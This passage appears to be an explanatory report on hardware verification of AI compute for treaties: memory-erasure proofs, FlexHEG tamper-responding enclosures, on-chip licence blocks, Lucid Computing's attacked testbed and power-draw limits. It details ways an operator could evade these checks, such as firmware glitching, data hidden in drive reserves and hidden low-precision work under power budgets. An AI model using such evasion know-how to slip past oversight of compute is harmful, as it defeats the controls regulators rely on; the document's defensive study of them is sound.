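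Some outgoing data, such as a GPU's temperature at a particular moment, can't be recalculated. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to the rules of the agreement, which would have to limit how much of this data can be sent out.

Chips can also leak signals by radio or through power lines. Cankaya recommends jamming and filters, and thinks that holding such channels below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to transmit, but a page of text would take less than a minute.

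### Can the prover trust the replay facility?

The replay facility handles the prover's weights and its customers' conversations, and some of the machines inside belong to the verifier. If one of those machines leaked data, it could expose the secrets that the hashes were meant to protect. Cankaya concedes that even a few bits could matter, since a single bit can answer a yes-or-no question about a secret.

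His design uses at least three small clusters from different suppliers. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts another. All the clusters receive the same data, and nothing leaves unless their answers agree. The prover also sees every message before it goes out and can change its timing. By default, each message contains little more than the hashes the verifier asked about.

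The verifier's machine can then leak information only by giving a wrong answer on purpose, so that the three disagree and no message appears. Each such fault could reveal one bit, so the parties would agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate if there were more.

Replaying a large model takes fast AI chips, and the verifier may not trust any that it can get. Cankaya proposes using a small, simple device that the verifier does trust to give the fast machine only the inputs and withhold the prover's claimed output. A compromised machine would then have to do the calculation because it couldn't copy the expected answer.

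A *zero-knowledge proof* might eventually make the facility unnecessary. The prover would show mathematically that its declared model produced the declared output, without revealing the weights or the text to any of the verifier's machines. Karvonen and colleagues consider this impractical. One published system needs about 800 seconds per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, so proving each token of a 2,000-token answer separately would take around 18 days.

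Cankaya is more optimistic because he would prove a whole finished answer at once, and only for a random sample. He calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of the work was false. His arithmetic is sound for checking finished text, but current proof systems work with whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions as they go, so the proof's calculation won't exactly match the chip's. Reproducing a chip's rounding inside a proof is still unsolved.

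## Can an operator prove that a cluster's memory has been erased?

Network taps record the data entering and leaving a cluster, but a cluster can also keep data in memory between jobs. An operator could train a secret model in short bursts between declared jobs and leave the half-finished weights on the machines. Erasing the memory regularly would destroy that progress, provided the operator could then reload only approved software and weights. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* proposes combining regular wipes with taps and recomputation, and reports the firm's first experiments.

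Wipes would also make limits on network speed more useful. If a rack could send out only 10 megabytes per second, copying a one-terabyte model off it would take about 28 hours. A wipe every few hours would erase the model before the operator could finish copying it.

So far Amodo Design has wiped nearly all the memory of a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card. It estimates that wiping one compute tray (a single server in a rack) of NVIDIA's GB200 system would take 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours with the disks included.

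### Erasing memory by filling it

In a *proof of secure erasure*, a machine proves that its memory holds only data the verifier specified. The machine fills its memory with random-looking data that it can't compress, and the verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. If the machine can return any part of the data on demand, its memory has no room for anything else.

Perito and Tsudik introduced the first software-based memory-erasure protocol in 2010, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025). Researchers wanted to clear malware from cheap connected devices such as sensors. Malware could read any secret key stored in such a device, so these protocols don't rely on one. Working without a secret key also suits AI verification, where the verifier may not trust the keys in the prover's chips.

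The early protocols required the device to be cut off from other computers, since a helper could otherwise answer for it. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) relaxed this requirement in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*. They allow the device to communicate with a helper, provided the helper is too far away to answer a challenge before the deadline.

The verifier can either send all the data over the network or send a short random seed from which the prover calculates it. Sending the full 500 terabytes for a rack would take a little under three hours on a 400-gigabit link. Amodo Design chose the seed, using the protocol from Bursuc and colleagues, so that the network wouldn't slow the wipe and the verifier wouldn't need to store a full copy.

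The second method provides somewhat less certainty because its proof assumes that the hash function behaves like a *random oracle*, an ideal function whose output nobody can predict without computing it. The proof for the first method needs no cryptographic assumption, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*.

### Why the values have to depend on each other

The prover can't just fill location 1 with a hash of the seed and the number 1, location 2 with a hash of the seed and the number 2, and so on. A cheater could throw those values away and recompute any of them with a single hash when asked. Amodo Design therefore calculates each value from earlier ones:

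*L*(*n*) = H(*n* ‖ *L*(*p*<sub>1</sub>) ‖ … ‖ *L*(*p*<sub>k</sub>))

Here *L*(*n*) is the value for location *n*, H is the hash function, and *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>k</sub> are the locations whose values feed into *L*(*n*). The locations and the links between them form a graph. To rebuild a missing value, a cheater first needs the values that feed into it, and may have to rebuild those too. Each hash in the chain needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't speed up the chain.

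Some values are still easy to rebuild, especially those near the start. The prover therefore fills its memory only with *robust* values, which stay hard to rebuild even if a cheater carefully chooses which other values to keep. Suppose the protocol requires *μ* robust values and the cheater has room for only *s* values. In the graphs that Bursuc and colleagues designed, at least *μ* − *s* of the required values would each take a chain of at least *γ* hashes to rebuild, whichever values the cheater kept.

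The verifier sets a deadline for each answer. If a cheater can compute at most *q* hashes in that time, the wipe is secure when

*q* < *γ*.

The cheater then can't answer when the verifier picks one of those hard-to-rebuild values. Its chance of passing *r* challenges is roughly (*s*/*μ*)<sup>r</sup>. In an example from Bursuc and colleagues, a device with 100 kilobytes of memory hides 6 kilobytes of malware, and 112 challenges reduce its chance of passing to one in a thousand.

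Small amounts of hidden data are much harder to find in a large system. By the same formula, a verifier would need about 3,500 challenges to find a hidden terabyte in a 500-terabyte rack with the same confidence, but about 3.5 million to find a gigabyte. At one challenge per millisecond, the first search would take a few seconds and the second almost an hour. The verifier must also calculate the right answers, though it can do this in advance.

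### Cutting the time from 61 hours

Amodo Design works through the example of 130 GiB of memory (about 140 gigabytes) filled with 32-byte values. That takes about 4.4 billion robust values. To reach them, the prover has to calculate many intermediate values, called *scaffolding*, and then discard them. The total is 9.1 trillion hashes, or more than 2,000 for every value it keeps. At the measured speed of 40.9 million hashes per second, the time is

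*t* = (9.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>) / (40.9 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 222,000 seconds,

or a little over 61 hours.

Such a large graph gives far more protection than the verifier needs. In this construction *γ* equals the number of robust values in the graph, so a cheater would need billions of hashes to rebuild a missing one. With a reply time of one millisecond, it can compute only

*q* = 40.9 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 0.001 = 40,900.

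The construction requires *γ* to be a power of two, and the smallest one above 40,900 is 65,536. The prover can therefore divide its memory into chunks of 65,536 values, each with its own graph. Each chunk takes up 2 MiB, so 130 GiB holds 66,560 of them.

Smaller graphs need less scaffolding per robust value. The amount grows roughly with the square of the base-2 logarithm of the graph's size, so reducing that logarithm from about 32 to 16 cuts the scaffolding by a factor of four. The processor can also work on many chunks at once, and Amodo Design used 32 CPU threads. If one thread can compute 40.9 million hashes per second, smaller graphs and parallel processing would together reduce the time from 61 hours to about half an hour.

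The safety margin is fairly thin, because 65,536 is only 1.6 times 40,900. A prover whose processor computed a chain of hashes more than 1.6 times as fast could rebuild a missing value in time. The verifier could use larger chunks, which would slow the wipe, or set a shorter deadline. Amodo Design considers one millisecond a safe overestimate, since reading memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and fast data centre switches add only microseconds. A deadline of a tenth of a millisecond would reduce *q* to 4,090, a sixteenth of *γ*.

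### From a Raspberry Pi to a GB200

An ordinary program can't fill a computer's whole memory. The operating system decides where the program's data goes, may move some of it to disk, and stops the program if it takes too much. Amodo Design therefore built its eraser into the core of a stripped-down version of Linux without display drivers. Overwriting the wrong part of memory crashed the machine.

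An early version wiped more than 1,900 MB of a Raspberry Pi 5's 2 GB of memory and all of an attached solid-state drive, but it was slow. The firm then sped it up by using several processor cores and saved working space by overwriting the instructions for calculating each value with the value itself. The test shows that the method can run on a real computer, but the firm describes no attempt to cheat it. The Pi's CPU and GPU also share one memory, unlike those in an AI server.

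Amodo Design next compared hash functions on a server with a 32-core AMD processor and NVIDIA H200 GPUs. It tested inputs of 56 to 192 bytes, because the graph needs many short hashes and most hash functions are designed for longer data. BLAKE3 was the only sensible choice on the GPU. The firm chose Dual-AES-PRF, a function built from the AES encryption standard, for the CPU. Using a different function for each type of memory makes it harder to use the GPU to help rebuild the CPU's missing values, or vice versa.

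Cryptographers should study the use of Dual-AES-PRF on the CPU before a regulator relies on it. A pseudo-random function of this kind is meant to look random to someone who doesn't know its key, but here the prover has to know the key to calculate the data. The security proof makes a stronger assumption, that the function behaves like a random oracle. This doesn't mean that an attack exists.

Amodo Design has already had to correct its results once. Its original calculation of the wipe time left out part of the requirement to fill memory only with robust values. Without that requirement, a cheater could discard the easy values and recompute them when challenged. The corrected figures rest on different kinds of evidence:

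| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Over 1,900 MB of 2 GB wiped on a Raspberry Pi 5 | Measured |
| 40.9 million hashes per second on the server's CPU | Measured |
| Reply time of 1 millisecond | Assumed |
| 61 hours for 130 GiB as one graph | Calculated from the measured hash rate |
| 43 minutes for a GB200 tray without disks | Extrapolated from tests on the H200 server |
| 1 hour 35 minutes to fill a 1-terabyte disk | Measured |
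| Over 24 hours for a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk | Extrapolated from the single disk |

A 43-minute wipe would probably be acceptable. If all the trays in a cluster could wipe at the same time, a daily wipe would take up about 3% of the cluster's working time. A 24-hour wipe would take up 14% even if the operator did it only once a week.

The disks are slow because solid-state drives often have a small, fast cache in front of much slower storage. The drive that Amodo Design tested had an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second. It reached that speed for about 12 GiB, then dropped to between 70 and 180 MiB per second, and averaged 160 MiB per second over the full terabyte.

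The 24-hour estimate may therefore be too high for better drives, or for several drives working in parallel. Eight equal drives written at once would take about three hours if nothing else slowed them down. The firm also plans to study data centres that keep storage outside the compute trays. The operator would then need to wipe only the fast memory in the trays, and could reload approved weights over a monitored link.

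### Where data could survive a wipe

The prover has to wipe everything at once. Otherwise it could move secret data to a second disk while it wiped the first, then move it back. It also has to wipe all the servers at once, because the verifier may not be able to see the traffic between them. Amodo Design is considering partial wipes to save time, but it would have to stop the prover from moving data this way.

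A short deadline doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. A signal in optical fibre can travel to a machine 100 km away and back in one millisecond, so a neighbouring server could easily store the random data and pass along the right answers, leaving the tested server's own memory free for something else.

Cankaya estimates that a server takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds to read its own memory, but one or two microseconds to read another server's memory over a fast network. A timing device close to the server might detect the difference, but he knows of no one who has demonstrated this in an AI cluster. Until someone does, the verifier would have to disconnect the other machines or wipe them at the same time.

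The operating system, drivers and eraser also have to stay in memory during the wipe. Amodo Design thinks a minimal version of Linux could bring this below 1 GiB in total, but it hasn't yet worked out how to include the GPU drivers. One GiB is too small for a large AI model but could hold a program or a lot of research notes.

Solid-state drives can also hide data, because they contain more physical storage than the operating system can address. Intel explains that drives use the extra space to replace faulty blocks and maintain speed, and that business drives have especially large reserves. If a tray had 15 terabytes of visible storage and 7% more in reserve, the wipe would miss about a terabyte. An ordinary operator couldn't use that space directly, but a state might be able to by rewriting the drive's firmware.

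Network switches have memory too, and Amodo Design doesn't yet know how to wipe it. The verifier could unplug the switches during a wipe only if it had another connection to each server, because its challenges normally pass through the switches.

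## How far have tamper-resistant enclosures and on-chip controls got?

A memory wipe can destroy a secret model and a network tap can help expose one, but neither prevents an operator from training another. Some designers therefore want to seal a rule-checking processor together with the AI chip, so that the chip works only while its owner follows an agreed rule. They call this a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG.

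By the end of 2026, no team appears to have publicly demonstrated a complete FlexHEG. Public sources include detailed designs, a mention of a prototype that measures power, and a record of eight attempts to destroy a GPU with explosives. Several funded builders have published little or nothing that outsiders could examine.

### How the parts fit together

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the fullest account of the design. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the paper.

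The central component is the *Guarantee Processor*, a small computer that observes the AI chip and checks its work against a rule. If the work complies, the processor signs a certificate of compliance, and the details of the model stay on the device. The rules are software, so the parties to an agreement could change them without building new hardware. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, so that it could recompute random samples of the chip's work.

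The *Secure Enclosure* is a protective shell around the processor and the AI chip. It could hold one chip, a server tray or a whole rack.

In the strongest version of the design, an *Interlock* puts the Guarantee Processor on the path that data and instructions take in and out of the chip. Because an Interlock handles the data itself, it can block transfers and, unlike a processor off to one side, doesn't depend on readings that the owner might fake. It can also encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure so that only approved chips can read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, would take computing power equal to about 3% of an H100's.

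Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising place for an outside team to add an Interlock, because a data centre can replace the card without changing the chip. Amazon already fits its own cards to NVIDIA's NVL72 racks. But the 72 GPUs in such a rack exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network cards. The card could read the GPUs' memory directly, although they acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker may be able to fake those readings.

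### Capping a training run across many chips

Suppose a treaty limits every training run to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A run on 100,000 chips reaches the limit when each chip has done 10<sup>21</sup>, which is very roughly a month's work for an H100. No single chip can detect this, so the Interlocks have to combine their counts.

Chips can't simply attach a running total to each message, because some operations would be counted twice. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, and B does 1,000 more and sends its result back, B's message would carry a total of 3,000. Chip A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000.

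Petrie and Aarne's solution is for each Interlock to keep a log with a separate count for every chip whose work could have influenced its data:

| Event | Log at chip A | Log at chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result and log to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B does 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result and log to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

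When a log arrives, the Interlock compares it with its own and keeps the higher figure for each chip. The number of operations behind a piece of data is then

*F* = *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> + … + *f*<sub>n</sub>,

where *f*<sub>i</sub> is the count for chip *i*. Once *F* reaches 10<sup>26</sup>, the Interlocks halt the run. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small beside the gigabytes that chips in a large cluster exchange.

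A developer might try to evade the cap by saving a half-trained model, starting a "new" run with the counters at zero and loading the model as if it were training data. Petrie and Aarne would have the Interlock log a hash of all outside data. An auditor would have to confirm either that the data is what the developer says it is, or that it already existed some months ago. With a three-month delay, a developer who wanted to reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations in ten runs would spend 27 months waiting. Developers could load small amounts of newer data without explaining it, as long as the log tracked the total.

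The method also assumes that each Interlock has an accurate count of the operations its own chip has done. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking this count from the chip's performance counters, the code sent to the chip, or its power use. If the counters recorded only half the work, the real limit would be twice the agreed one. A verifier that distrusted the chip maker would need at least one other source to check the counters against.

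### Why a broken seal is sometimes enough

A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows afterwards that someone has opened it. This is enough for checking the past, because an operator who secretly breaks a rule wants to look compliant, and opening an enclosure to reset a counter would risk an inspector noticing. If the operator has opened 5% of its enclosures, an inspector who examines 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, provided the damage is recognisable.

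Petrie and Aarne think a team could adapt existing seals and cameras to AI data centres in two to ten person-years. Nuclear inspectors already use similar equipment. Researchers have defeated some older seals, but defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips undetected would be much harder than defeating one.

Enclosures that only reveal tampering can't enforce a promise about the future. Suppose a country accepts the training cap for five years but withdraws in the third. It could cut open every enclosure in front of the inspectors, take out the Guarantee Processors and train whatever it likes. The broken seals would only confirm what the country had already announced. To hold it to the cap, each enclosure must be *tamper-responding*, meaning that it permanently disables the chip before anyone can reach the processor.

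A mesh of fine conductors in the enclosure's wall can detect a break-in, because cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance. The sensors need a battery so that a thief can't disable them by unplugging the server. When they detect a break-in, a capacitor could send a destructive voltage through the chip. Alternatively, the chip could contain thousands of *antifuses*, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, and be designed to fail once they close. Engineers could add capacitors to existing boards, but antifuses would require a new chip.

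The enclosure could also derive a secret key from the electrical properties of its own wall. Cutting the wall would destroy the key, even without a battery. This works well for protecting stored data but less well for disabling a chip after tampering. The key would have to decrypt something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware, and one rogue employee who leaked the decrypted firmware might make every chip usable without its key.

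Strong enclosures exist for smaller devices. IBM and Private Machines sell four cryptographic devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such equipment. No one has publicly broken the current models, although researchers extracted a key from an older IBM device. The two companies publish little about how their protections work. This is common in hardware security but awkward for a treaty, because the other side would want to inspect the design.

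An AI chip is harder to enclose because it gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Air, coolant or at least the heat itself has to get through the wall, and every opening gives an attacker a possible way in. Repairs are a problem too. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3, which used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times. Hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Not every fault requires replacing a part, but a sealed rack would need spare chips inside to keep running after those that do.

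False alarms would also cost more. If each of 100,000 enclosures wrongly detected a break-in once every thousand years on average, the system would destroy about 100 working chips a year.

Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best available enclosures, but that the cost of defeating each one is hard to estimate. That cost matters because a spy may need to open only one enclosure to steal a model's weights, whereas a country trying to escape a training cap would have to open thousands.

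### What the funded builders have shown

Much of the known funding for this work came from a 2024 grant round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists Amodo Design and the startup TamperSec among the recipients.

Amodo's grant was for general support, so it did not commit the firm to building an enclosure. Amodo has since published work on network taps, bandwidth limits and memory wipes, but apparently no enclosure design or test.

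TamperSec describes enclosures as its product. In a job notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that the product prevents changes to AI chips at the scale of nanometres, which would stop attackers from stealing model weights or disabling governance controls. One advertised job was to design the tamper-detection parts, including sensor layers, so the firm was evidently still developing them. There appears to be no public test of a TamperSec enclosure by the company or anyone else.

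Saturn Data received $500,000 in 2024 to work on prototype FlexHEGs, according to a grant record in Longterm Wiki's *To support work on prototyping flexible hardware-enabled [chip] governors, or “FlexHEGs”*. No public account of a resulting device has been found. Saturn Data may have built one privately, since hardware security companies often keep their designs secret, but a regulator can't credit the company with a device that no outsider can assess.

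Two other sources mention prototypes but give no results. An undated profile in PL Network's startup directory says a team has "demonstrated prototypes" of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing FlexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements. Power is a sensible thing to measure because an owner would find it hard to fake the readings without altering the hardware, but a power meter can't stop a chip from working.

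The most detailed public tests concern the last step of a tamper response, destroying the chip. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 BSides Las Vegas talk supported by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, describes eight trials with small commercial explosives. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect.

The trials show that an explosive can destroy a GPU, but they don't support the speaker's view that the method is reliable and ready for immediate use. Each trial used a different arrangement, so they don't show how often any one arrangement would work. The speaker also left connecting the device to a tamper sensor for future work, along with getting the certification needed to transport and handle it without a licence. Detecting an attack in time, without false alarms, is harder than destroying the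 GPU.

### A licence check in firmware or in silicon

Offline licensing, in which a chip needs a valid licence to keep running, is simpler than a FlexHEG because it doesn't have to determine what the chip is computing.

In 2024 James Petrie, who co-wrote the FlexHEG design, proposed a firmware-based control that would use security hardware AI chips already contain. The chip maker would release new firmware that periodically checks for a licence, and secure boot would block any firmware the maker had not signed. *Rollback protection* would prevent the chip from running older firmware that lacks the licence check.

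Firmware is the quickest route because a chip maker can update chips already in use. New silicon takes far longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new circuits to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI work. If chip makers began at the start of 2027, the transition would finish between late 2030 and late 2034.

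A chip's owner may be able to remove a licence check by replacing the firmware that contains it. In a *glitching* attack, the attacker briefly disturbs the power supply while the chip checks the firmware's signature. A chip without suitable protection may then accept firmware that its maker never signed and that has no licence check.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, tries to remove this single point of failure. He would scatter thousands of small circuits called security blocks across each new chip. Every block controls some simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and checks licences independently:

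1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its operation is disabled.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence for that number with a private key.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
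5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops working until another licence arrives.

An owner can't reuse an old licence, because the random number will have changed. The chip also holds no secret to steal, since anyone may know the public key. The issuer can simply stop issuing licences, so it doesn't have to find a smuggled chip or send it an "off" signal.

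To use the chip without licences, an attacker would have to bypass a large number of blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Suppose a method works on each block 99% of the time. The chance that it works on all of 1,000 blocks is

0.99<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. This holds only if the blocks fail independently. A flaw in their shared design could open all of them at once, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography.

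Working from published circuits, Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million transistors, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. One compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, which at four transistors per gate puts each block at just under 40,000 transistors. His paper is a design proposal, and its abstract mentions no working chip or simulation.

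The system would also need a licensing service that could handle heavy demand. In one scenario, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. A power cut would reset every allowance to zero, so if a data centre lost both power and its connection to the issuer, its chips would stay off until someone delivered new licences by another route.

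It is also uncertain how well the blocks would resist a direct physical attack. Petrie argues that the features on advanced AI chips are too small for most common ion-beam tools to edit. In a separate LessWrong comment, jonathan h put the limit of gallium beams at about 7 nanometres, finer than his figure of 9 to 12 nanometres for the smallest features on an H100. He credited the H100 figure to the AI model Claude, so it needs checking. If he is right, Petrie's defence depends more on an attacker having to make thousands of edits per chip than on each edit being impossible.

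### The targets for 2025 and 2027

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo on the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website, proposed to demonstrate "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. It rated the component technologies between 2 and 6 on the nine-point technology readiness scale. The aim was to bring all of them to at least 7, the level at which a prototype works in realistic conditions.

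On the public evidence, the builders missed that target by a wide margin. The memo had made the target conditional on a consolidated research effort, but the 2024 grants went to separate teams. Progress on the hardest part was also uncertain. In *flexHEG*, a talk from February 2025, the AI safety researcher Dalrymple (2025) divided the design into six smaller problems and said they were "still not all completely solved". Dalrymple was confident that engineers could write software without exploitable bugs, but less sure that anyone could secure hardware against physical attack.

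Two months later, Petrie and Aarne called for large-scale deployment by 2027. They chose that year because companies planned to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030, and AI developers might still be using the same hardware long afterwards. They budgeted $10 million to $100 million for a tamper-evident version. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining them. They expected deployment within two to four years if the parts were easy to integrate with current hardware, which put 2027 at the optimistic end of their range.

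Large-scale deployment of FlexHEG hardware in 2027 now looks very unlikely. A firmware licence or a basic system of seals and cameras could arrive sooner because neither needs a new chip, but each would offer much less protection than the full design.

### Could someone abuse the controls?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect FlexHEG to be most distinctively useful between countries, where abuse would also be most dangerous. A state that helped design the hardware could hide a way to switch off its rival's chips. It could also make those chips produce occasional errors that slowed research without anyone realising why. Aarne and Petrie compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme.

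Publishing the design would let each country check it for hidden functions and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips, though scans can miss changes to a chip's dopants. Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying three Guarantee Processors from different manufacturers and letting any two overrule the third.

Dalrymple adds that the device should never let an authority secretly read or alter the owner's data, whatever updates it receives later. It should also work without an outgoing connection and restrict computing only under policies that the owner can see. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* treats enforcement as optional. A device that only verifies would have no official off-switch, but it would still need protection against a hidden one.

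The designers' main safeguard against misuse of the official controls is to require several parties to approve every change. The Guarantee Processor would accept a new rule only if, say, five of seven named countries had signed it. No country could impose a rule alone, and any three could block it.

Multi-party approval protects owners well against unwanted new rules, but using it for licences could give a minority the power to shut everyone down. If three countries refuse to sign a new rule, the chips keep running under the old one, but the chips stop if those countries refuse to renew a licence that also needs five signatures. Petrie and Aarne would use licences to make owners install updates, so a FlexHEG that enforced new rules this way would have the same problem.

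The signing keys need protection from both theft and loss. A thief with enough of them could unlock every chip, and if the keys were destroyed, every chip would be permanently without a licence. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different locations, but each copy must also be guarded.

A permanent minimum level of service would limit the damage. Dalrymple wants updates to be able to rule out certain future restrictions irreversibly. Petrie and Aarne describe a fallback that nobody could revoke, under which a chip without current approval would run more slowly but not stop. The fallback would have to be slow enough for the limits to matter but fast enough to be useful to owners. Fixing a security flaw in it would also require the owners' cooperation, and an owner who was exploiting the flaw would have good reason to refuse.

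## What will Lucid Computing's sixteen-GPU testbed show?

No skilled team appears to have deliberately tried to break any of the complete systems described so far. Lucid Computing, the startup that also offers location proofs, plans to arrange such a test. According to its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the company will fit verification equipment to two servers, each with eight NVIDIA H100s, inside a government-funded research institute. An independent team will then attack the equipment while the servers do the institute's ordinary work. Lucid calls the intended result an *attacked pilot*.

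So far this is a plan. Lucid hasn't named the institute or given a start date, and no test results appear to be public. Amodo wrote after 28 July 2026 that Lucid was already operating the testbed, while Lucid wrote of starting the project in its own undated announcement. Lucid has allowed 18 months for the project, so even if it started in July 2026, it would run until January 2028.

The site should be clearly better than Lucid's earlier laboratory in Sunnyvale, California. Lucid's *Lab Access Program* offered researchers free use of one cabinet in a working data centre, but didn't guarantee any GPUs.

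### One job, from start-up to receipt

Lucid wants to check where computing happens, how the operator uses it and which model is loaded. Suppose the institute declares that one server will spend tomorrow answering researchers' questions with an approved language model, and will do no training. This declaration is the *job manifest*, a signed description of the work. Lucid's design would then operate roughly like this:

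1. When the server powers on, a control module starts before the main processor. It checks the firmware of the server's other components and anchors the server's identity in hardware. The module is built around an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.
2. The TEEs in the CPU and GPUs sign reports on the running software and the loaded model.
3. Questions and answers pass through a programmable network card and a traffic shaper. These devices restrict traffic, measure it and assign questions to machines at random.
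4. The control module signs readings of the server's power use.
5. A separate computer in the cluster, the *Assurance Node*, compares all this evidence with the manifest and with the agreed rules.
6. The Assurance Node issues a signed receipt with the result.

The random assignment in the third step presumably makes it harder for an operator to send hidden instructions to a chosen machine inside an ordinary-looking question.

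Each receipt also contains a hash of the one before. In simplified form, receipt *i* is

*c*<sub>i</sub> = Sign(node's key, H(*c*<sub>i−1</sub>) ‖ *m*<sub>i</sub>),

where *m*<sub>i</sub> is the result of the latest check. If the operator deleted receipt 40, receipt 41 would no longer match the one before it. But the operator could still cut off the last few receipts without breaking the chain, and anyone who stole the node's key could write a new chain. A verifier would therefore want each receipt soon after the node issued it.

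Lucid never copies or keeps the full traffic, so there is less confidential data to steal than in Amodo's pilot, where the operator stores its traffic for later recomputation. But nobody can settle a dispute by going back to the original data. Lucid also intends to build proofs of concept for recomputation, which would require the operator to save at least some inputs and outputs.

The design uses several overlapping kinds of evidence so that it doesn't depend on a single root of trust. Three independent checks that each missed a kind of cheating 10% of the time would all miss it only once in 1,000 attempts, but the checks here aren't fully independent. A forged CPU report would also undermine the GPU's report, and every receipt comes from the Assurance Node. An attacker who controlled that computer might not need to fool the other devices.

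### Who attacks the system, and how hard?

Lucid builds the equipment and fixes the faults the attackers find. The institute controls the attacks and writes the test plan, which Lucid doesn't see in advance. Before testing begins, Lucid and the institute will agree on a procedure for publishing the results, including the failures.

This arrangement is good because Lucid can't prepare only for the attacks it expects, or keep quiet about an embarrassing one. The institute's team is to try getting in through the chips' debugging ports, replacing the memory that holds firmware, forging attestation reports, faking power readings, hiding network traffic, flooding the system with data and tampering with the hardware. This list is much broader than the scope of Quarkslab's audit of BlindAI, which covered one program.

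The institute also runs the servers, so its attackers can have the same access as a dishonest operator. But they will lack such an operator's motive and may hesitate to damage machines that colleagues are using. Lucid hasn't said how many people will attack the system, for how long or with what budget. If the system survived two weeks of attacks by three people, that would be useful evidence that it could resist an ordinary company that wanted to cheat, but weak evidence that it could resist a state with a semiconductor laboratory.

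Lucid sets four targets for the project:

- Estimates of computation from power use should be within 10% of H100 benchmarks.
- The system should detect an unauthorised change in the GPUs' location.
- It should detect network traffic above approved limits.
- Lucid should repair every vulnerability rated High or Critical that the test finds.

### A 10% error in estimating computation

The first target measures how well the estimate works on known jobs. A cheater could still hide more than 10% of the work by changing how much energy each operation needs.

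Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how much computation a perfectly accurate power meter could miss. The total energy a machine uses is

*E* = *r*<sub>d</sub>*C*<sub>d</sub> + *r*<sub>h</sub>*C*<sub>h</sub> + *E*<sub>0</sub>.

Here *C*<sub>d</sub> and *C*<sub>h</sub> are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, *r*<sub>d</sub> and *r*<sub>h</sub> are the energy each operation of that kind takes, and *E*<sub>0</sub> is the energy the machine would use without them. The meter measures only *E*.

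On an NVIDIA A100, a declared 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. A hidden 8-bit operation could use as little as 0.51. A verifier has to accept readings at the top of the range because a job with no hidden work might produce them. An operator whose declared work ran at the bottom of the range could use the remaining 1.09 picojoules per operation to run two hidden ones.

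Hidden work also needs free time on the chip. In the worst case, the declared job uses 42% of the A100's capacity and hidden 8-bit work fills the other 58%. The chip does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, so the hidden work comes to 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity over the same period.

That figure is an upper limit because it assumes that every quantity simultaneously takes the value most helpful to the cheater. But Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hides at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The strongest extra checks, which include rerunning the declared work under the operating conditions the verifier observed, lower the upper limit to 0.059. The numbers will be different for the H100, but the same problem applies. Rerunning declared work could therefore improve Lucid's power check more than a more accurate meter would.

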